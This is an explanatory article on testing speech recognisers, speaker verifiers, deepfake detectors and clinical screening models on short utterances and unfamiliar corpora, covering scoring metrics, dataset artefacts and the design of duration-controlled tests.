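# Testing speech systems on short utterances and unfamiliar corpora

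## Speech systems, their corpora and how they are scored

A speech system here is any program that takes recorded speech and returns a transcript, a label or a score. Developers usually test such a program on recordings set aside from the collection they trained it on. It often scores very well on those recordings and much worse on others. Testing on short utterances and unfamiliar corpora checks whether a program that does well on one collection still does well on shorter clips or on recordings that somebody else collected.

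An utterance is a continuous stretch of speech that a system processes as a unit, lasting from under a second (a "yes") to about half a minute. A corpus is a collection of recordings that one team gathered and labelled under one procedure.

### Five kinds of system

Automatic speech recognition (ASR), the most familiar of the five tasks, turns speech into text. It has a large public scoreboard, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which compares 86 recognisers on 12 datasets.

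Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Deepfake detection, the task of deciding whether a human or a machine produced the speech, grew out of speaker verification. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) recounts that attackers could get past speaker verifiers with synthetic voices, so researchers built countermeasures. The field still uses terms from that period, calling genuine human recordings "bona fide" speech and synthesised or converted speech that someone passes off as genuine "spoofed".

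Language identification is often the first of several steps, and its result determines which recogniser gets the audio or which language a helpline replies in. *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026) gives the example of a call in Maithili that goes to a Hindi recogniser, so that every later component works from bad input.

Clinical speech screening aims to detect conditions such as depression, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria (poor control of the muscles used in speaking) from a person's speech. The medical basis is that Parkinson's disease can change loudness, pitch, articulation and speaking rate, and depression can change intonation and choice of words.

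### How a corpus comes about

Building a speech corpus involves choosing who speaks, into what microphone, in which room, from a script or freely, where to cut the audio, and what label to attach. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017) describe their choices for *VoxCeleb* step by step. They took a list of 2,622 well-known people and downloaded the top 50 YouTube results for each name plus the word "interview". Software then tracked the faces, checked that the lips moved in time with the sound to exclude dubbing and voice-overs, and compared each face with known pictures of the celebrity. They set strict thresholds to keep wrong labels rare, which meant discarding a lot of footage. This left 153,516 utterances from 1,251 people, with a minimum length of 4 seconds and an average of 8.2.

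Because of how it was collected, VoxCeleb contains famous people who speak for at least four seconds with their faces in view.

Clinical corpora are much smaller, and their makers recruit the speakers. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) examines five of them. One, Neurovoz, has 112 speakers of Castilian Spanish, 54 of them with Parkinson's disease, who hold vowels, repeat sentences and talk freely. Another, MDVR-KCL, has 37 people who read a passage and chat into a smartphone. In some depression corpora, a person counts as depressed if they score above a cut-off on a questionnaire, while another uses a clinician's diagnosis, so "depressed" means slightly different things in different corpora.

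The audio also has to be cut into utterances. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tests recognisers on long telephone conversations. Most of the recognisers it tests need short input, so it tries cutting the audio by hand, with two automatic segmenters, and into fixed windows of 30 and 60 seconds. Transcription conventions differ too. The LibriSpeech audiobook transcripts leave out fillers such as "um", while the AMI meeting transcripts keep them.

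Developers split a corpus into a part for training and a part for testing. A random split puts clips of the same person on both sides, so in a screening test a model can match a test voice to a training voice and copy its label. The usual remedy is a speaker-disjoint split, in which no person appears on both sides. Nagrani and colleagues made one for verification by holding back the 40 celebrities whose names begin with E, but the clips of those 40 came from the same website, through the same search and face checks, as everyone else's. The later *VoxCeleb2* (2018) introduced a corpus of over 6,000 celebrities, also from YouTube, trained on it and tested on VoxCeleb1, so the test used new voices in the same kind of recording.

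Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) point out in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* that, in screening, training and test sets with entirely different speakers can still share recording conditions, language, speaking task, recruitment and mix of labels. A test on held-out recordings from the training corpus is an in-domain test. A cross-corpus test uses a corpus that was not used to train or choose the model.

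### Shift, artefact and shortcut

Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the data that developers trained a system on and the data that people test or use it on. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, write the data as recordings X with labels Y, drawn from a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

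P(Y) is the prevalence, the share of positive cases, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of recordings within each class. Either can change between training and test. Prevalence ranges from 11% to 52% across the five depression corpora that Polak and colleagues pooled.

Suppose a hospital records its Parkinson's patients on a ward where a fan is running, and its healthy volunteers in a quiet office. The fan's hum is a dataset artefact, a property of how the corpus was made that happens to correlate with the label. A model trained on these recordings may learn a shortcut, separating the two groups by the hum and ignoring the voices. Some papers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. A speaker-disjoint test will not expose the shortcut, because the fan was also running for the patients in the test half. In a hospital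 with no fan, a model that relied on the hum would call nearly everyone healthy.

Speaker identity, like noise, can be an artefact. If each person in a corpus speaks only one language, a system can learn to recognise speakers instead of languages. To prevent this, the TidyLang Challenge 2026 uses a corpus of more than 4,474 people who each recorded speech in two to ten languages (*Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss*, 2026).

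An evaluator should ask separately whether a system works on other data and whether it works for the right reason, because a single test score mixes the two. If the second hospital also has a fan on its ward, a model that relies on fan noise can still score well there. Deepfake detection has a similar problem. According to work that King cites, genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at their ends than fakes in both the 2019 and 2021 datasets of ASVspoof, the main public challenge series. A good score on one dataset after training on the other would therefore not rule out that the detector relies on silence. Conversely, a screening model may use real signs of disease and still fail at a new site because the recordings there are too noisy for anyone to make out those signs. A better microphone would help that model, but not one that relies on fan noise.

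### Three scores

Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for recognisers. Software lines up the system's transcript with a human reference transcript and counts the smallest number of word changes that turns one into the other. With S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and N words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the reference is "please call the clinic before noon on Monday" and the recogniser returns "please do call the clinics before noon Monday", there is one insertion ("do"), one substitution ("clinics") and one deletion ("on"), so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. WER weights all errors equally, so losing "not" raises it as much as losing "the".

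A mistake raises the WER more in a short utterance than in a long one. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) gives the example of a recogniser that turned "summer's" into "some of us", which is usually counted as one substitution and two insertions. These three errors add 10 percentage points to the WER of a thirty-word sentence, but if "summer's" were the whole utterance, the WER would be 300%. The WER can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found that Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, got stuck repeating itself and reached a WER of 2,161% in the worst case.

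The count also depends on how evaluators clean up the text first. They normally strip punctuation and capitals, and often fillers, from both transcripts. When de Oliveira and colleagues left the punctuation in, word accuracy fell by about ten points for two recognisers that never output punctuation.

The equal error rate (EER) is for detectors that choose between two classes. Take ten trials of a speaker verifier, with a similarity score for each pair of recordings:

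| Pair of recordings | Scores |
|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Different speakers | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |

The evaluator picks a threshold, and the system accepts every pair that scores above it. At thresholds of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, the system wrongly rejects one of the five true matches (a miss). It accepts none of the five impostors at 0.55, one at 0.45 and two at 0.35 (false alarms). The miss and false-alarm rates are both 20% at 0.45, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%.

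Real figures are far lower, at least in-domain. The best system in the original VoxCeleb paper had an EER of 7.8%. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) reports 0.12% on one of the official VoxCeleb1 trial lists, for a system trained on VoxCeleb2 and a further corpus. That is an excellent result on YouTube recordings of celebrities.

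AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The table has five same-speaker and five different-speaker scores, which form 25 pairs. The four highest same-speaker scores exceed all five different-speaker scores, and the fifth, 0.3, exceeds three of them. The same-speaker score is therefore higher in 20 + 3 = 23 pairs, and the AUC is 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

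Language identification has more than two classes, so researchers often use macro-F1. The F1 score for a language combines the share of the system's predictions of that language that are correct with the share of that language's clips that the system found. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across languages, so a rare language counts as much as a common one.

### Self-supervised encoders

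A self-supervised encoder is a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, for instance by learning to predict hidden stretches of audio. The common ones (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM) output a vector of 768 or 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound, as *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (2023) describes. Developers then train a smaller classifier on these vectors. Pretraining lets them use plentiful unlabelled speech when labelled speech is scarce. Li and colleagues' verifier uses an encoder pretrained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled audio in 143 languages.

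Such encoders now dominate language identification and deepfake detection, and they are common in clinical work. They are less common in speech recognition, where only 19% of the systems that Srivastav and colleagues counted in March 2026 used one, and the best of those ranked 53rd.

A system's pretraining data can also overlap with a test corpus that its classifier never trained on. In *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) found that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were weak on most of their test sets but held up well on the one from ASVspoof 5. They guess that this is because both encoders had trained on Libri-Light, which was also used to build several of the fakes in that test. An evaluator who checks only the classifier's training data could easily miss an overlap of this kind.

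### Shorter utterances and a different corpus

Two of the most common shifts that speech systems face outside the laboratory are shorter utterances and recordings from a different corpus. They tend to occur together, partly because of how people build corpora. VoxCeleb has no utterances under four seconds. Many training pipelines for recognisers drop very short clips or give them less weight, and *Back to Basics* (2026) lists this practice among the likely reasons why such clips produce so many errors. A one-second clip is therefore unfamiliar to the model and also contains little information. Fernandes and Choudhary point out that the sounds that separate related Indian languages, such as the tones of Punjabi or the implosive consonants of Sindhi, are sparse, so one second of speech may contain none of them.

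Corpora also differ in how their recordings are cut, and so in utterance length. Read audiobook sentences, telephone turns and voice commands differ in duration as much as in microphone and room. Lengths can change even within one experiment. Dao and colleagues trained their detectors on random four-second clips and tested them on complete files. When a system trained on long read sentences is tested on one-word commands from another laboratory, its score may fall because the utterances are shorter, because the corpora differ in other ways, or both. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

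## How accuracy falls as utterances get shorter

Most speech systems make more errors on short clips than on long ones. A speaker verifier with an equal error rate of 2% on full utterances can reach 13% on one-second clips cut from the same recordings. This drop in accuracy has three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

The simplest reason accuracy falls is that shorter utterances contain less information. One second of speech holds only about a dozen speech sounds, and training can't supply what the speaker didn't say. Developers also usually train on clips of a fixed length, often two to four seconds, so a system may fail on one-second clips partly because its training included none. Training on shorter clips should help in that case. Short utterances may also differ in content. People who speak for one second tend to say "yes", "hmm" or "stop", often in the middle of a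 conversation, while people who speak for ten seconds tend to say whole sentences. Murmurs and commands may be hard to process for reasons other than their length.

The design of an experiment determines which of these causes it can reveal. If researchers shorten long recordings, the speakers, microphones and manner of speaking stay the same, so different content can't explain much of the loss. If they also train a separate model for each length, they remove the length mismatch, and lost information is the main remaining explanation. If they instead sort a corpus by the natural length of its files, all three causes can operate at once.

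### Speaker verification

A speaker verifier converts each recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that summarises the voice. It compares the embedding of a test recording with that of an enrolment recording, made when the speaker registered, and accepts the speaker if the two are similar enough. The embedding also partly reflects what the person said. This hardly matters in a long recording, because it contains nearly all the phonemes (speech sounds, about 40 in English) and their effects average out. A one-second clip may contain only "s", "t" and a couple of vowels, so its embedding depends heavily on which sounds occurred. Two clips of the same person can then have less similar embeddings than clips of two people who used similar words.

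Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification*, 2025) tested a verifier on VoxCeleb1, cutting each test utterance down to a piece from its middle. The verifier used ECAPA-TDNN, a common network design. Its equal error rate (EER) was 2.05% on full utterances, 5.39% at two seconds, 12.82% at one second and 26.83% at half a second. Guessing gives 50%, so at half a second the verifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

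They also varied the number of phonemes while keeping the amount of text about the same. A speech synthesiser cloned each voice from a two-second clip and read out a text that contained 7, 16, 26 or all 42 of the phonemes in their inventory. The EER on this synthetic speech was 13.73% with 7 phonemes, 9.64% with 16, 9.23% with 26 and 8.63% with 42, so most of the drop came between 7 and 16 phonemes. In a separate check, they looped short clips to 15 seconds and concluded that extra duration alone did not explain the benefit of adding synthetic speech.

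This directly supports the idea that short clips fail because they contain few speech sounds, but the synthetic voices weaken the evidence somewhat. Clones lose some of the speaker's identity. With two-second prompts, cloned speech alone gave an EER of 8.72%, compared with 5.39% for the original two-second clips. A synthesiser may also read a text limited to seven phonemes badly, because such a text is unusual. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

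Training on shorter clips recovers part of the loss. In *DAME*, Jung, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers on two-second crops from VoxCeleb2. They tested them with full utterances on both sides, and with five seconds of enrolment speech against a one-second test clip. The second test resembles telephone banking or a smart speaker, where a customer registers once with a longer recording and later says a short phrase. The test sets were VoxCeleb1-O, the original VoxCeleb1 trial list, and VOiCES, a corpus recorded with distant microphones in noisy, echoing rooms. The table gives EERs for a verifier based on ResNet34, a convolutional network.

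| Training | VoxCeleb1-O, full | VoxCeleb1-O, 5 s against 1 s | VOiCES, full | VOiCES, 5 s against 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s crops (baseline) | 1.02% | 4.33% | 5.30% | 17.50% |
| 1 s and 2 s crops | 1.02% | 3.35% | 5.78% | 15.63% |
| 1 s and 2 s crops, DAME | 0.92% | 3.29% | 5.75% | 15.60% |
| Baseline, then fine-tuning on 6 s crops | 0.95% | 4.59% | 4.97% | 18.63% |

The baseline's error on VoxCeleb1-O is 3.3 percentage points higher on one-second tests than on full utterances. Including one-second crops in training removes about one point of that increase without raising the error on full utterances. The other two-thirds remains even though the verifier has trained on clips as short as the test clips. The information lost in shorter clips probably explains most of this remainder, though a better training method might still reduce it.

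DAME (Duration-Aware Matryoshka Embedding) also trains the opening part of the embedding to work as a smaller embedding in its own right. For ResNet34, whose embedding has 256 numbers, the one-second crops mainly train the first 32 and the first 64 numbers, while the two-second crops mainly train the first 128 and the full 256, on the reasoning that a short clip carries only enough information to fill a small embedding. At test time the verifier uses the whole embedding. Compared with ordinary training on mixed lengths, DAME lowers the error only slightly for ResNet34 (from 3.35% to 3.29%) and more clearly for ECAPA-TDNN (from 3.97% to 3.66%). Most of the improvement over the baseline, which is 4.84% for ECAPA-TDNN, therefore comes from training on short crops.

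The last row of the table shows the opposite change. Developers often finish a verifier by fine-tuning it on longer clips with a stricter training rule that requires a wider gap between speakers. This improved the full-length scores but worsened the one-second scores. The effect was strongest for ECAPA-TDNN on VOiCES, where the full-length EER fell from 4.84% to 3.93% while the one-second EER rose from 18.53% to 22.67%. A developer who compared the two versions only on full utterances would have picked the one that does worse on short phrases.

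Testing on one-second clips adds 3.3 points of error on VoxCeleb1-O and 12.2 on VOiCES, which was recorded in noisy rooms. But the error grows by a larger factor on VoxCeleb1-O, about 4.2 times compared with 3.3 on VOiCES. Whether short clips hurt accuracy more on unfamiliar recordings therefore depends on whether the increase is measured in points or as a ratio.

#### What a verifier learns from longer training clips

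The experiments with different crops show that training length matters, but not what changes inside the system. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *PhiNet*, a verifier that lets researchers inspect this. A phoneme recogniser first marks where each sound occurs in both recordings. PhiNet then compares the "n" in one recording with the "n" in the other, does the same for every other phoneme the recordings share, and averages the results with a weight for each phoneme. Training sets these weights, so researchers can see which sounds the system relies on.

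They trained versions on clips of one to five seconds from VoxCeleb1, and one version on a random mixture. They then tested each on VoxCeleb1-O with whole utterances and with only the first two seconds:

| Length of training clips | EER, whole utterance | EER, first 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8.41% | 12.55% |
| 2 s | 5.95% | 10.97% |
| 3 s | 5.67% | 12.05% |
| 4 s | 6.36% | 15.22% |
| 5 s | 6.56% | 19.25% |
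| Mixed, 1 to 5 s | 6.87% | 12.19% |

The error rates of the versions trained on two to five seconds differ by less than one point on whole utterances, but range from 11% to 19% on two-second clips. Every version was tested on the same clips, so differences in their content or the information they contain can't explain that spread. It is the clearest evidence here for a training-length mismatch. Lost information also raises the error rate, because even the version trained on two seconds makes nearly twice as many errors on two-second clips as on whole utterances.

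The phoneme weights may explain the mismatch. All versions ranked the phonemes in a similar order, with "n", "s" and "m" near the top, but the version trained on five-second clips put most of its weight on a few of these, while the one trained on one-second clips spread its weight more evenly. Almost any five seconds of English contain an "n", so a system trained only on five-second clips can depend on it. When the clips last only two seconds, one of the recordings may have no "n", and the system then has to rely on sounds to which it gives little weight.

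This account is plausible, although Ma and colleagues did not test it, for example by removing the "n" from long clips and checking whether the five-second version loses more accuracy than the others. PhiNet is also less accurate than an ordinary verifier. ECAPA-TDNN reached 3.40% on whole utterances after training on two-second clips of the same corpus, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to the best current systems.

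Mixed crops helped in the DAME experiments, but PhiNet did worse on two-second clips when Ma and colleagues drew the training length at random than when they fixed it at two seconds. With random lengths, nearly all the phoneme weights settled around 0.5, so the system weighted most phonemes about equally. They suggest that the best weight for a phoneme depends on the clip length, so varying the length gives the training contradictory signals. If that is right, the problem is probably peculiar to PhiNet, which must use one fixed weight per phoneme at every length, unlike an ordinary verifier. The DAME experiments also mixed a much narrower range of lengths.

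### Deepfake detection

A deepfake detector searches for traces that a speech generator leaves, such as unnatural detail in some frequencies or sound transitions that a human vocal tract would not make. These traces are faint and scattered over the recording, so a shorter clip contains fewer of them and may contain none that the detector can pick up.

Some detectors also use a scoring method that favours long files. Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025), in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, trained on 3.5-second segments and scored each test file by sliding a window of that length along it in half-second steps. A ten-second file gives 14 windows, but a three-second file is too short to fill one. On several test sets, their error rates generally fell as files got longer.

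Two other 2025 studies also sorted test files by their natural length. One of them, *RawTFNet* (Xiao, Dang and Das, 2025), trained a very small detector on segments of about four seconds from ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on ASVspoof evaluation data. The EER was above 10% on files under two seconds and about 5% on files of two to four seconds. It rose slightly on files of four to eight seconds and fell again on longer files, of which there were few. The dip near the training length would fit a detector that does worse on files either shorter or longer than its training segments. Xiao and colleagues offer that explanation only tentatively, and the small rise could equally come from the particular files in those groups.

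Xuan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fake-Mamba*, trained on segments of a similar length, 4.175 seconds, also from ASVspoof 2019. They tested on In-the-Wild, a corpus of about 32,000 real and fake utterances from uncontrolled conditions. Their detector feeds the output of XLS-R, a self-supervised encoder, into a network that reads the sequence in both directions. The EER by file length was:

| File length | Under 3 s | 3–4 s | 4–5 s | 5–6 s | Over 6 s |
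|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EER | 9.75% | 4.45% | 3.60% | 2.83% | 2.71% |

Here the error keeps falling past the training length, so there is no sign that longer files cause trouble. Most of the loss in accuracy occurs below three seconds. The choice of network also mattered more for short files. Error rates for six variants ranged from 9.44% to 15.14% on files under three seconds and from 2.71% to 5.48% on files over six. The best variant under three seconds was not the best at any greater length, so a ranking of detectors can depend on how many short files a test set contains.

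Both of these studies compare short files with different, longer files, so the fakes under three seconds may have come from different generators than the longer ones, and the genuine clips from different speakers and sources. Fake-Mamba was also tested on a corpus unlike its training data. Its 9.75% is therefore a fair estimate of its performance on short clips from In-the-Wild, but a poor estimate of the effect of short length alone.

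In *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a detector could catch a scammer at the opening "Hi". They trained each detector separately for input lengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, using about 1.8 million utterances from six public corpora, and tested it at the same length. They used clean test recordings and five degraded versions, with telephone-style compression and lost data packets. The EERs below are averages over all six conditions. RawNet2 and AASIST are established detectors, and Shi and colleagues designed S-MGAA for short inputs.

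| Detector | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 21.38% | 4.43% | 2.43% | 1.70% |
| AASIST | 5.88% | 4.73% | 2.10% | 0.99% |
| S-MGAA (best version) | 3.44% | 1.50% | 0.75% | 0.36% |

Each detector was trained and tested on utterances of the same length, so a length mismatch can't explain the rise in error. The error grows about sixfold for AASIST and nearly tenfold for S-MGAA as utterances shorten from two seconds to half a second. This is good evidence that losing information can greatly increase error on its own.

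The loss of accuracy also depends partly on the detector's design. RawNet2 and AASIST perform about equally at one second, but at half a second RawNet2's error is more than three times AASIST's. Half a second of speech evidently contains more usable traces than RawNet2 extracted, so its 21% error reflects the limits of the network as well as those of the audio. Only the best result at each length, which is 3.44% at half a second, gives some idea of what the audio allows. Poor line quality increases the error further. S-MGAA's error at half a second rises from 2.70% on clean audio to 4.95% under the heaviest degradation.

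These figures cannot be compared directly with those from Fake-Mamba. S-MGAA does better on half a second of audio than Fake-Mamba does on files of three to four seconds, but the test sets, training data and clip selection methods all differ. The shape of each curve still shows how that system's accuracy changes with utterance length.

### Speech recognition

Recognisers lose accuracy on short clips for some reasons that don't apply to verifiers and detectors. A recogniser uses the surrounding words to work out what was said, for example to tell "two" from "too", and a one-word clip has no surrounding words. Short clips also have a larger share of their sound near the edges, where a cut may have removed part of a word.

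When an utterance is short, many recognisers may also output fluent words that nobody spoke. In these systems, an encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing a likely next piece based on the sound and the text so far. In learning to do this, the decoder also learns what written language usually looks like, which researchers call its language prior. Clear, plentiful sound mostly determines the output, but when there is little sound, the prior has more influence.

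In *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances* (2020), Keung, Niu and colleagues gave an early demonstration that an attentional recogniser can produce overlong transcripts of short clips. They trained one only on LibriSpeech, whose audiobook readers are mainly American, and ran it on 39,323 clips from the British National Corpus. The clips were spontaneous conversations that British speakers had recorded on portable tape machines in the early 1990s. Each had 5 to 15 words and lasted at most 15 seconds. For 170 clips, or 0.4%, the recogniser output at least 200 characters, and some transcripts exceeded 600. For one 13-second clip about a proposal for representation, it mostly repeated "hm" and "hu".

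An older type of recogniser, which moves through the sound frame by frame, was trained on the same books and produced no transcript of this length. The two were about equally accurate on LibriSpeech, with WERs of 4.7% for the decoder-based system and 5.5% for the frame-by-frame one, so an in-domain test did not reveal the problem. Keung and colleagues looked at the attention weights, which show what part of the sound the decoder is using at each step. The decoder moved steadily forward on normal clips but kept returning to the same stretch of sound on the runaway clips.

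The study tested two repairs. Decoders usually get a small bonus for longer transcripts because they otherwise tend to stop too early. Removing the bonus left only 11 of the 170 runaway transcripts but raised the WER on LibriSpeech from 4.7% to 6.7%. Training a separate model to predict the right length, and cutting off anything more than 1.3 times longer than predicted, left 10 and did not affect the LibriSpeech score. The study is mostly about unfamiliar recordings, since accent, style, noise and equipment all changed together. The clips were short, but not especially so compared with those in the other experiments here.

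Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020, but very short clips still cause trouble. *Back to Basics* tested seven widely used recognisers in 2026 on several kinds of difficult speech. Its short-utterance set contains naturally short clips of fewer than six words from YODAS, a large collection of speech from the internet. The 318 English clips average 1.2 seconds. A separate set contains recordings cut off by hand in mid-sentence or mid-word, with only the remaining words counted as correct. Those English clips average 3.9 seconds. The table also gives the hallucination error rate, which is meant to capture errors that change the meaning.

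| Recogniser | WER, short clips | WER, cut-off clips | Hallucination error rate, short clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7% | 38.1% | 20.5% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 39.8% | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7% | 13.0% | 23.3% |
| Nova 2 | 43.2% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Scribe V1 | 57.2% | 12.9% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 15.3% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 10.6% | 27.3% |

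Of the seven recognisers, Gemini 3 Pro is the most accurate on cut-off clips and the least accurate on short ones. Its average error on the benchmark's clean read speech is 3.8%. For six of the seven, a cut-off edge on a four-second clip does fairly little harm to accuracy, which suggests that cut words are not the main reason for the errors on short clips. The comparison isn't exact, because an edge affects a larger share of a one-second clip than of a four-second one.

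The WERs overstate the problem in one respect, because a single wrong word weighs heavily in a clip of two or three words. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate is well below its WER, and lower than that of three recognisers with better WERs. The sample also contains only 1,590 words at most, so a gap of one or two points between recognisers means little. Independent annotators had an average error rate of 4.7% across the whole benchmark, so the speech is generally intelligible, but people may well do worse on isolated 1.2-second clips.

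*Back to Basics* suggests that, besides a lack of training on very short clips, the errors may come from little acoustic evidence combined with mistakes by the software that finds where speech begins and ends, and from decoders whose language prior fills in a plausible continuation. These explanations are only suggestions, since the benchmark did not retrain any recogniser on short clips and most of the seven are commercial systems whose training data are not public.

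Results in other languages give some support to the account based on the prior. For Japanese, Korean and Chinese, the benchmark counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. Whisper's error on short Japanese clips was 154%, so it must have inserted a lot of text that nobody spoke, but its hallucination rate on those clips was only 9.4%. A few clips may have produced very long outputs while most produced ordinary ones, much as in 2020, which would explain both numbers.

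#### Error by length in Indian languages

*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recognisers on a new benchmark of about 100 hours of speech in 22 Indian languages. The utterances vary widely in natural length, so the results show where accuracy starts to fall. In calculating error rates, the paper counts several spellings of a word as correct where Indian usage varies, which matters most for short clips.

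The three best recognisers made many more errors on clips under four seconds, and their error rates levelled off at about 17% to 20% beyond eight seconds. The weakest recognisers did badly at every length. In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise for very short utterances in five Indian languages, across several open models with different architectures. They attribute it to limited phonetic context and to effects at the edges of the clip. Some of those models don't use the kind of decoder described above, so the language prior can't be the whole explanation.

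By contrast, Microsoft's Azure speech service became less accurate as clips got longer. Its error rose steadily from 42% on clips under two seconds to 73.5% on clips over 25 seconds. Bhogale and colleagues report the pattern without explaining it. Basu and colleagues saw a mild rise on long utterances in their own tests and attributed it to accumulating errors, but Azure's rise of more than 30 points is much larger. A service that stopped transcribing partway through, or dropped stretches of speech between pauses, would produce this pattern. Counting deleted words separately for each length would show whether this happened. Whatever the cause, Azure would have been underrated against its competitors in a test of only long clips and overrated in a test of only short ones.

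### Different content in short speech

Of the three possible causes, different content has the weakest support, mainly because researchers have seldom isolated it. In Vimarsha, length probably varies with speaking style, since the corpus combines read sentences with telephone conversations, where people often answer in a word or two. Gemini 3 Pro's error was about 22% on read speech and nearly 39% on conversation. If more of the short clips come from conversation, as seems likely, some of the apparent effect of length is due to speaking style and the telephone line.

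Speaking rate may contribute too, because some short clips are also very slow, such as one that contains a drawn-out "hmm" and a pause. Errors in Vimarsha were lowest at 8 to 12 characters per second and rose sharply at both extremes. On the slowest speech, under two characters per second, even the best recogniser had an error of 67.4%.

The way Bhogale and colleagues chose their internet recordings could also have made the short clips harder than usual. They kept clips with noise, laughter or similar sounds, as well as clips on which three recognisers' transcripts clearly differed, measured as a share of characters. One character is a larger share of a short transcript, so short clips may have passed this disagreement filter more easily, and those that passed would be ones that recognisers find difficult.

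The short clips in *Back to Basics* include murmurs of agreement, greetings and one-word commands, which differ from sentences in more than duration. A recogniser might fail on "hmm" because the clip is brief, or because its training transcripts left such sounds out. Separating these causes would require clips of equal length from the same corpus, some naturally short and some cut from longer speech. The two sets in *Back to Basics* come close, since both draw on YODAS, but their English clips differ in length, averaging 1.2 and 3.9 seconds.

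The developer of a voice assistant may not need to separate the effect of length from the effect of the kind of speech. Its users say "stop" and "next", so a test set of natural commands estimates how often the assistant will get them wrong. The distinction matters when the developer wants to reduce those errors. Training on one-second pieces cut from audiobooks would help with a length mismatch, but would probably do little for a recogniser whose training data included few of the murmurs of everyday conversation.

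## Building a short-utterance test that measures only duration

To measure how much accuracy a system loses because clips are short, an evaluator needs short and long clips that differ only in length. Usually the speakers, the words and the share of silence also change with length, as does the way software pads clips that are too short for the network. The evaluator has to decide how to handle each of these differences, starting with where the short clips come from.

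### Cutting long recordings or collecting short ones

Evaluators can cut short clips from long recordings, which keeps the speaker, microphone and topic the same. But these clips differ from the short utterances people naturally say. A one-second piece of an interview may start halfway through one word and stop halfway through another.

Alternatively, testers can collect naturally short utterances, such as "yes" or "stop". These are realistic, but they differ from longer utterances in wording and speaking style as well as duration, and they often come from a different corpus.

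Researchers also have to choose between natural and constructed utterances when they study unusually long speech. In *From Monolingual to Multilingual*, Alabi, Herreilers and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers for seven South African languages on utterances of up to 30 seconds. On naturally longer utterances, one recogniser's average WER rose from 32.9% to 35.4%, but its WER for isiXhosa fell from 40.2% to 38.7%. The long isiXhosa recordings may have been easier. The team also built sequences of 60 to 240 seconds by joining utterances from the same speaker, with 0.12 seconds of silence between them. Errors grew with length in the four languages they plotted, which did not include isiXhosa. Joined speech has seams that natural speech lacks, and Alabi and colleagues recommend authentic long recordings for future work.

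Cut clips are better for measuring the effect of duration, and natural ones are better for predicting what users will experience. Evaluators should use both when they can, because the difference between the results is also informative.

Cutting the audio for a speech recogniser test means cutting the reference transcript to match. The simplest way is to cut between words, using a transcript that gives the time of each word. A cut through a word tests how the recogniser handles part of a word, rather than the effect of duration.

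### Where to cut

Zhao and colleagues took their short clips from the middle of each recording, partly to avoid empty ones. The position matters because recordings often begin and end with silence, and in some corpora the amount of silence correlates with the label.

*Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, a 2019 paper on the ASVspoof 2019 challenge, describes a network that detected replayed recordings much better when trained on the last four seconds of each file than on the first four, and the replayed files tended to end in longer silence.

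In the part of that challenge with synthetic speech, the difference in silence is reversed. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured a median of 0.77 seconds of silence before the genuine speech and 0.05 seconds before the fakes. If an evaluator built a test from the first second of each file, a typical genuine clip would contain about a quarter of a second of speech and a typical fake nearly a full second. A detector could then do well by measuring the silence.

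Cutting clips from the middle avoids most of this. A random position is also reasonable if it is away from the ends and the same for every length. The one-second clip should lie inside the two-second clip, the two-second clip inside the four-second clip, and so on.

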